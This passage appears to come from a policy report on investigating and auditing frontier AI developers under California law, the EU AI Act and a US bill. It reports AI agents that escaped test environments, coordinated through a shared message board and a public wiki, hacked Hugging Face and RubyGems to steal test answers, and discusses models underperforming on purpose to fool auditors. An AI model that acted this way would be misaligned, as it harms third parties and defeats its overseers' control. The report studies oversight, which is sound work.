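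### Whether the summer's incidents met California's definition

California's deadlines may not have applied to the summer's incidents at all. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
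3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to produce such behaviour.

No one is known to have died or been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third kinds. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says only that the position is unclear.

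The uncertainty seems to come from the fourth kind. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One could argue that the agents got around OpenAI's controls and that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not escape. But the state would also have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute both points for much longer than 15 days.

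A definition based on observable events would avoid most of this argument:

> A critical safety incident includes any event in which a frontier model (a) enters or alters another person's computer system without permission, or (b) acts on a network outside the environment its developer meant to confine it to. This applies during training, testing and internal use, whether or not anyone suffers harm.

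The second clause is necessary because agents can misuse a system that is open to everyone. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI confirmed its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. If a wiki lets anyone edit its pages, a company could say that its agents had permission.

The second clause would also cover many trivial events, such as a model downloading a harmless software package from a site that its developer forgot to block. Developers could include those in the quarterly report, and the 24-hour deadline could apply only to events under the first clause and any others that the developer cannot quickly explain. The first clause should produce few reports, since Anthropic found three such cases in its review of 141,000 test records.

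Bauer-Kahan's office says that AB 1 would expand the definition to cover the summer's incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has also asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Unless the law changes, the public may not learn much from it. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but on Snow's reading the law would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so the summary could omit it.

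### Whether reporting duties make developers investigate less

A developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look. Anthropic's lawyers, for example, might have advised against its voluntary search if each discovery could have led to a fine.

There is little direct evidence about AI developers, but research on American data breaches makes the worry plausible. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing full reports, because a court might later order the company to hand them over. Those lawyers feared private lawsuits more than regulators, but a company could react to a reporting duty the same way.

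Companies could have a strong financial incentive to avoid looking for incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lost sales, and outsiders would expose one in four unreported incidents. If the company avoids looking and outsiders expose the incident, it pays the $2 million anyway plus a penalty. Looking and reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty exceeds $6 million, since a one-in-four chance of paying $8 million has an expected cost of $2 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company that never discovered the incident might not have violated the reporting duty.

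A law can reduce developers' incentive to stay ignorant of problems by requiring them to investigate. American product-safety rules treat a manufacturer as knowing what it would have learned from a reasonable investigation, and normally give it ten working days to investigate. A frontier-AI law could require developers to keep test records for a year, run an automatic search for outside connections after every test, and have a person examine the results each week.

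Leniency for those who come forward also helps. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has received more than two million reports. A frontier-AI regulator could similarly reduce or waive penalties when a developer finds an incident itself and reports it on time, provided it has not hidden anything or ignored an earlier warning. Five large companies may not behave like thousands of pilots, whose licences are at stake, so the regulator should monitor whether leniency is working. If almost every report arrives after a victim or journalist has made the incident public, developers are either not looking for incidents or not reporting the ones they find until they are exposed.

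There are already signs of this. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May, and that outside researchers revealed the attack in September.

### A request under Article 91 of the AI Act

Incident reports answer questions that lawmakers thought of in advance. A targeted request lets the regulator ask about something it has just learned, or compare how several companies handle the same problem. The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the procedure:

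1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. It can skip this step.
2. The Commission identifies its legal basis. It may ask for the documents that the Act already requires a provider to write, or for other information that it needs to assess compliance. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.
3. The request states its purpose and specifies the information required.
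4. The Commission sets a deadline. The Act contains no standard number of days.
5. The request warns of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
6. The company answers. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires a company that needs more time to ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. A file that does not open or contains malware does not count as received, so sending one does not meet the deadline. The Commission can also arrange to receive some information in near real time. Each request restarts the five-year period in which the Commission may impose a fine, normally up to a limit of ten years.

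It is less clear what happens when a company does not reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company only if it ignores that one too. But the European Commission's *Article 101* permits a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not mention a second request. The Commission has probably chosen to warn companies first. A warning is reasonable for a general survey, but after a serious incident it could waste weeks, so the Commission should state in its first request whether another will follow.

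### The first European requests

News reports date the Commission's first requests to 24 August, 26 August or 1 September 2026, but these dates are consistent with each other. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that the AI Office sent the requests, titled "Simple request for information", on Monday 24 August. His law firm represents AI providers, so he was in a good position to know. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and that a spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests.

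The September date comes from later publicity. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported the news on 1 September, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) traces that date to a midday press briefing.

The figure of 30 companies is also easy to misread, because Euractiv applies it to the questions about copyright, which went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Virkkunen did not say how many companies received the safety questions. The safety questions covered protection against the theft of models by people or by AI, outside evaluators' access, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Cornelißen adds that most requests went to companies not already talking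 informally to the AI Office.

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had been in such talks since at least July. In September, the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that requests went to both companies in October. By then, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

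The questions to the two companies were more specific than those in the August survey. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc writes that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

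### Whether the AI Act covers an escape from testing

The two companies could argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

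An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it could enforce it once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but does not show that the Act grants it. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. Scannell seems to have the better argument if the Commission wants to fine a company for the escape itself.

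The Commission has a stronger case when it requests information, because both companies also sell models in Europe and must assess and reduce the risks of those models. A model's escape during testing is evidence about whether the same staff, monitoring and containment are good enough for the models they sell. Legislators could resolve the remaining questions by making the exemption end as soon as a model acts on a system outside the test environment.

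### A model request

A developer asked to "describe your measures to prevent loss of control" can respond with a long essay that nobody could prove false. The following request to Tarn is for facts that an inspector could check.

Under Article 91(1) of the AI Act, the Commission could request information from Tarn to assess whether it has identified and reduced the risk that the model it sells in the EU will enter outside computer systems, as Article 55 requires. The request could cover 1 January to 30 November 2026. Within 10 working days, Tarn would have to list every occasion in that period on which the model, or a version in development, connected to a system outside the environment Tarn had assigned to it, or state that there were none. For each connection, Tarn would give the start and end times, the model version, the system reached, and when and how it learned of the connection. It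 would also state how many test runs took place, how many it searched for such connections, and how it searched them. Within 20 working days, Tarn would supply complete logs for each of these occasions and for the 50 test runs that began closest to the times listed in the request's annex, along with every version of its written rules on network access during tests. It would send everything to the Commission unredacted, marking each business secret and explaining why it is one. Under Article 101, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

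Question 2 prevents Tarn from answering "none" without looking. The 50 extra logs provide a rough check on its search, and because the Commission chooses the times at random, Tarn cannot pick the tests that look best. If 5% of runs had an unlisted connection, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If only one run in 1,000 did, the chance would be about 5%. The sample can therefore expose a careless search but would probably miss a rare hidden incident. Because the stated purpose concerns a model already on sale, it is harder for Tarn to refuse on the ground that the connections happened during testing.

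Article 91 does not require a company to preserve records before it receives a request. Tarn could legally have deleted some of these logs in October, unless another rule required it to keep them. That is another reason for a standing duty to keep such logs for a year.

### Interviews and the right to silence

Documents record what a company decided, but often leave out who objected and what people misunderstood. An investigator could learn from Anthropic's test logs that a connection was open, but would have to interview the people who set up the test, preferably separately, to learn why Anthropic and Irregular each failed to close it.

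Article 91 covers documents and information but not interviews. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets the Commission interview anyone who agrees. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel oral testimony through a civil investigative demand. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October for documents on safety incidents. But the FTC's task is to protect consumers, so an AI-safety regulator should have its own power to question staff.

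A power to compel answers can conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. American companies do not have this right, but their employees do. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents from a company, even if they are damaging, but may not make it admit an infringement. The same approach would probably apply to AI, so the Commission could ask Tarn when it learned of a connection but should not ask why it failed to take adequate precautions.

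A statute could require employees to answer the regulator's questions while preventing prosecutors from using those answers against them, except in a case about lying to the regulator. Engineers would then have less reason to stay silent about their own mistakes. But a compelled interview can complicate a later criminal case, so investigators who suspect a serious crime should talk to prosecutors before holding one.

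### Protected disclosures by staff

An employee can tell the regulator that a company's answers are false, or that a team has stopped recording failures. None of the regulator's other ways of getting information works well against a developer that lies consistently.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of whistleblowers it protects. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices an open connection might not qualify, and neither would a contractor at an outside testing company. Yet these are the people most likely to have noticed the fault in Anthropic's tests. A better law would protect anyone who learns of a danger through their work, including contractors and former staff. Bauer-Kahan's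 office says AB 1 would strengthen the existing protections.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and separate channels for complaints and for companies that build products on others' models. EU whistleblower law covers contractors and former workers, but it may do little to help an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer can dismiss her under American law.

Protection from dismissal may also not be enough when much of an employee's wealth is in company shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. A statute should cancel any contract term that penalises a report to the regulator.

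Some tips will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so the regulator should check them against records before acting. It also has to protect the source during these checks. If only three engineers knew about a deleted log and the regulator asked for it, the developer would suspect those three. The regulator can instead ask for a month of logs from several teams, or send similar requests to several developers.

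### Trade secrets and the regulator's own files

Developers have good reason to worry about who reads their answers. A description of a safeguard's weaknesses would help an attacker, and a training method can be worth a great deal to a competitor. These concerns justify restricting access to the answers, but not withholding them from the regulator. The developer should send the regulator complete documents and propose redactions for the public version.

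The Commission's rules guard well against excessive redaction. In formal proceedings, it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy document by document, supply a version for disclosure, and briefly describe what each redaction hides. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. When the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object before disclosure. A regulator should use this power early if a developer redacts whole pages and explains only that they are "commercially sensitive", because other developers will otherwise copy the practice.

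California relies more on secrecy. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law, and limits access to internal-use reports to officials who need them. That makes candid reporting more likely, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acted on a warning. The yearly anonymised summary helps only a little because, with so few companies, a summary detailed enough to be useful may identify them. The state could publish a fuller account of each incident after the developer has fixed the fault.

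The regulator's files would also attract spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, stored chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but could not rule out that they had read it.

The regulator can best protect sensitive files by not collecting them. It rarely needs its own copy of a model's weights, and inspectors can read the most dangerous test results at the developer's offices. When the regulator does collect material, it should keep each company's files separate, record who opens them and delete them on a fixed date. Outside specialists should regularly test its security by trying to break in. If they succeed, the regulator should notify the affected developers as quickly as it expects developers to notify it.

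## Auditing laboratories and their models

A developer can answer every request on time and still be wrong about its own safeguards. Auditors can find such errors by checking the answers themselves. They also need to examine the versions the developer's own researchers use, which may be much less tightly controlled than the model on sale.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose auditors go to Tarn, the invented coding company, to check its claim that no model can reach an outside computer during a cyberattack test. They first agree the scope with Tarn in writing. Tarn would probably prefer to limit the audit to the model it sells, but the auditors should include research versions and internal tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors can be right about a well-controlled flagship product and still miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.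 It also recommends that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

Tarn then gives the auditors network logs, a list of staff and accounts on its test machines. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason.

The auditors run a program that tries to reach outside addresses from every test machine, on a day Tarn doesn't know in advance. They repeat a sample of Tarn's tests to see whether they get the same results, and check that the model they are testing is the one Tarn uses. They also read a year of the forms on which engineers confirm that a machine is isolated, looking for signs that nobody checked the machines, such as one person signing 300 forms in the same minute. They interview the engineers separately.

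If the auditors find that two of Tarn's 400 machines can reach a software-download site, their draft report gives the rule Tarn broke, the evidence, the seriousness of the fault, and anything they could not examine. Tarn can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, and the auditors keep its comments on file with their response. Others need that record to tell later whether the auditors softened a finding because Tarn was right or because it complained.

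The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would set a timetable for the larger assessments by IVOs. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate softer wording before the government sees it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it will change, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether those changes are enough. Some reports will reach officials with mistakes in them, but that seems a minor drawback when the developer's reply follows so soon.

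Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If an official thought the redactions excessive, the Under Secretary would have another 30 days to review them. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give the evaluator more control by having it publish its own review, including its opinion of the company's redactions. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely, even for how it behaved during the review. Anthropic's proposal is better because a company that summarises its own audit will tend to put the favourable findings first.

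An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking a company's management and security once or twice a year, reviewing each major training run or release as it happens, and automatically monitoring fast-changing things such as filter settings. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO report at least every six months, and a supplementary one within seven days if the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

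### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What auditors can do with it | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside, as a customer | Try to get past the safeguards of the product on sale | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Queries to several versions, with filters off | Measure the model's abilities and how much the filters block | A model that holds back during tests |
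| The model's written reasoning, and the probability it gives each possible next token | Look for signs that it recognised a test or chose a worse answer | Anything the model does not write down |
| Weights | Study the model's internal computations, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | How the company uses the model |
| Source code and training records | Check which data and safeguards went into each version | Changes that nobody recorded |
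| Internal systems, documents and staff | Follow a model from training to use, and compare the rules with what people do | Careful, deliberate concealment |

Auditors most need access to a model's weights when the model may be underperforming on purpose. A model that deliberately fails a test will often pass after a little training on correct answers, so auditors who can retrain it are harder to fool. To check Tarn's claim about its test machines, however, auditors need network logs and access to the machines, and access to the model would not help.

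A regulator should ask only for the access it needs to check a particular claim, even if the law entitles it to more. This makes refusals easier to judge, because the developer has to explain why the auditors cannot have that specific access.

### Access under the EU's rules

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the AI Act, if the answers to information requests are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives. Its request for access to a model must state much the same things as a request for information.

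The European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 in July 2026. Article 2 lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can include everything that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also specify a minimum speed. If a provider allowed only one question a minute, a test with 30,000 questions would take three weeks.

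The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could collect the secret questions and train on them. But the same logs help the provider detect theft, and an evaluator's account with access to the weights would be a valuable target. A sensible compromise would be to stop logging the questions and answers but keep records of who connected, from where, and how much data left the provider's systems. The Regulation's wording allows this.

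Article 3 requires the Commission to check the independence of the outside experts it appoints. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before, and whether the expert has had contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. An absolute ban would be difficult in practice, since Irregular, Apollo Research and other specialists learned much of what they know by working with developers.

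A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. Companies therefore cannot easily use objections to delay an evaluation. Under Article 4, the Commission can also keep a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which allows it to begin an evaluation within days of an incident.

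These rules have two weaknesses. Experts must remain independent during their appointment, but Article 3 sets no waiting period afterwards, so an expert could hope for a contract from the same provider a month later. And Article 92, like Article 91, gives the Commission no express power to interview the people who built the model.

### Four levels of assurance

A company that had a three-week test and one that had inspectors in the building all year can both announce that they "passed an independent audit." Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

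| Level | Time | Access | What a clean result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring failures in safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to several systems; samples of logs; incident records; interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting in the areas sampled |
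| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights of all models; any record or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources |

At AAL-1, the auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant for cases where that assumption would be reckless, such as an agreement between the United States and China that each side must verify.

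The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. It counts the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 the authors thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act would have average revenue of at least $1.67 billion a year, so a $1 million audit would cost it at most 0.06% of revenue.

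An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed Anthropic's open connection in the summer, because the fault was in the test network, not the model. An AAL-2 audit might have missed it too. Anthropic found three cases in about 141,000 test records. If each case was in a single record, auditors who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

An automatic search of every record would have had a much better chance and costs far less than a full AAL-3 audit. Regulators should feel free to take one demanding element from a higher level when a particular risk calls for it. The levels are more useful as a way to tell the public how much an audit proved than as fixed packages to buy.

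### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

| Auditor | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff (enacted law) | The Commission | The EU budget |
| Experts appointed under Article 92 (enacted law) | The Commission | The Commission |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer |
| IVO under California's SB 813 (enacted law) | The developer, if it wants one | Normally the developer |
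| Registered auditor under California's AB 1405 (enacted law) | The company under audit | Normally the company under audit |
| Embedded evaluator under California's AB 1 (bill) | The state | Should be the state, through a levy on developers |

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and that the BSA, a software trade association, opposed them, arguing that a California-only regime would add to a patchwork of rules.

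SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become a designated independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO may charge clients market rates, but its payment cannot depend on the result, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

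Earlier versions were stronger because they would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply. Amendments on 24 August removed both, which BSA welcomed. California will therefore have rules for auditors before it has its own standards for the models they audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version that would also have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. That is wiser, because a company could otherwise use a lenient auditor to protect itself against lawsuits by people it had harmed.

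California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists their duties. Each report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the same systems at the client.

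The rule for auditors who move to a client is weaker. An early draft would have barred them from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start work for the client the week after it ends. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, which are strict about money but were not written with AI models in mind.

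Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists, and that splitting the work prevents one institution from holding all the power over AI. But they say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere, and they want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

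### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts would have risked losing one of the firm's largest clients.

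Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine or ban them. Fees on listed companies and brokerages fund the PCAOB, and the SEC supervises it.

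Inspection seems to have helped. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. He found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The PCAOB deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

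The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, so that KPMG staff could tidy up the files in advance. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. Anyone who inspects AI auditors should expect similar attempts and wait as long as possible before choosing which audits to examine.

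Better evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it did not, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. The regulator changed several things at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most. Software is also harder to measure than factory emissions. Still, the study is strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the client no longer chooses and pays them.

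The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their IVOs, but with some protections. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict, but it might also encourage them to list many minor faults in every report so that they have already reported whatever goes wrong later.

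The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But revoking the licence would then be almost the only way to hold an IVO to account, and an official may hesitate to do that when only two or three IVOs exist. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. When prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought this was partly because they feared being left with three.

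Congress could reduce these problems by having developers pay a set fee to the Under Secretary, who would assign each developer an IVO for two or three years and then move that IVO to another company.

### Inspectors who stay

Companies behave better than usual when an auditor visits. AB 1 would have California assign evaluators to work inside large developers rather than visit them. American nuclear plants have had a similar arrangement for decades.

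The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began placing resident inspectors at reactors in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident a year later. The inspectors are government employees with an office at the plant. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees, and forbid the plant's staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can normally stay at one site for up to seven years, so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

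Resident inspectors did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the pressure. The acid had been leaking for years while the inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's review concluded that its staff had known about acid deposits and failed to follow them up. The operator had also given the agency inaccurate information.

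American reactors have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than in the early 1980s, but it is difficult to say how much the programme contributed, because the industry also set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island.

In one respect, the case for resident evaluators is stronger in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor changes little from year to year, whereas a developer may give a new model access to its internal systems months before the next audit. A resident evaluator could attend the meeting where staff decide this and ask to see the test results first. But evaluators who work alongside the engineers every day will start to share their assumptions, and their technical knowledge will quickly become outdated if they stop doing research.

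Both problems suggest short postings of perhaps two years, in teams of at least three or four. The evaluators should report to a manager outside the company who can send in specialists without notice. If the regulator had 16 people for each developer, as in the earlier budget, four could be resident while the other 12 ran tests, searched logs and visited. Davis-Besse also suggests that anything odd the residents write down should be treated as unresolved until somebody outside the laboratory has explained it.

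### Keeping the weights safe from the auditors

Every outsider with access to a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe, threaten or hack. Auditors who work for several developers could also carry secrets between them, even by accident. And testers can cause harm without stealing anything, as in the misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

The simplest way to protect the weights is to have auditors work at the developer's offices, on its computers, and take out only their results. A limit on outgoing data makes theft very slow. If Tarn's model has 150 billion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 300 gigabytes. Ten thousand test answers of five kilobytes each come to about 50 megabytes. Under a limit of 100 megabytes a day, the auditors could take out all their answers in one day, but copying the weights would take a thief more than eight years. Compression would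 shorten that somewhat.

Auditors can also run tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, which hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models that nobody was using for real work.

Developers can use security as an excuse to limit scrutiny. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could restrict note-taking and copying during its yearly compliance audit and require auditors to read documents on its premises. Requiring on-site reading is reasonable, but auditors who cannot take notes will struggle to support a finding that the company disputes, and nobody can check their work later. Auditors should be able to write whatever they need and leave the notes in a locked room at the developer's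 offices, with a sealed copy for the regulator.

### Too few auditors

Auditing a frontier developer takes people who understand model evaluation, computer security, biology and company management. Hardly anybody knows all four, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Many suitable people own shares in the developers. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the developer they audit, but others with a stake could take a narrower role if they disclosed it. Recent employees could likewise serve as specialists on one technical question.

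The usual financial rules are hard to apply to such a small industry. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is a warning sign. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to get below 15%, and at least 11 to get below 10%. Most auditors would therefore need other kinds of work, or the threshold would have to rise. This problem would largely disappear if the regulator paid the fees.

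The shortage also affects what a law should demand in its first year. If Congress required AAL-3 audits of every large developer at once, the same few dozen people would have to sign all the reports and would have little time to read them. It would be better to begin with AAL-2 audits of the four or five leading companies, add complete log searches, and extend the duty as more auditors finish their training. The regulator's staff should do some audits themselves, even if they contract out the rest, because people who have never done an audit will find it hard to recognise a bad one.

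### Signs of a box-ticking audit

An auditor can follow every step and learn nothing. This often happens without bad faith, because documents are easier to check than behaviour and friendly clients are pleasant to work with. Certain patterns should worry a regulator:

- The auditors tested only the product on sale.
- Reports on different companies have the same paragraphs in them.
- Every fault concerns paperwork, such as a missing signature or an outdated policy.
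- The report lists no limits on access, although the auditors spent three weeks at a company with thousands of staff.
- Incidents keep revealing faults that the last audit should have found.

The last is the most telling, but it depends on something going wrong. A regulator can test the auditors sooner by planting faults. With the agreement of one or two senior people at a developer, it could leave a harmless connection open on a test machine, or slip a false confirmation form into the files, and see whether the auditors notice. The connection should lead only to a computer that the regulator controls. If an IVO misses four out of five planted faults, the regulator has good reason to reread everything else that IVO has approved.

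## Requiring developers to fix what an audit finds

An auditor can show that a filter is weak or a connection is open, but usually cannot make the developer fix it. The regulator therefore needs the power to order fixes and a routine for checking that developers make them. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would provide only part of this.

### From a finding to a closed case

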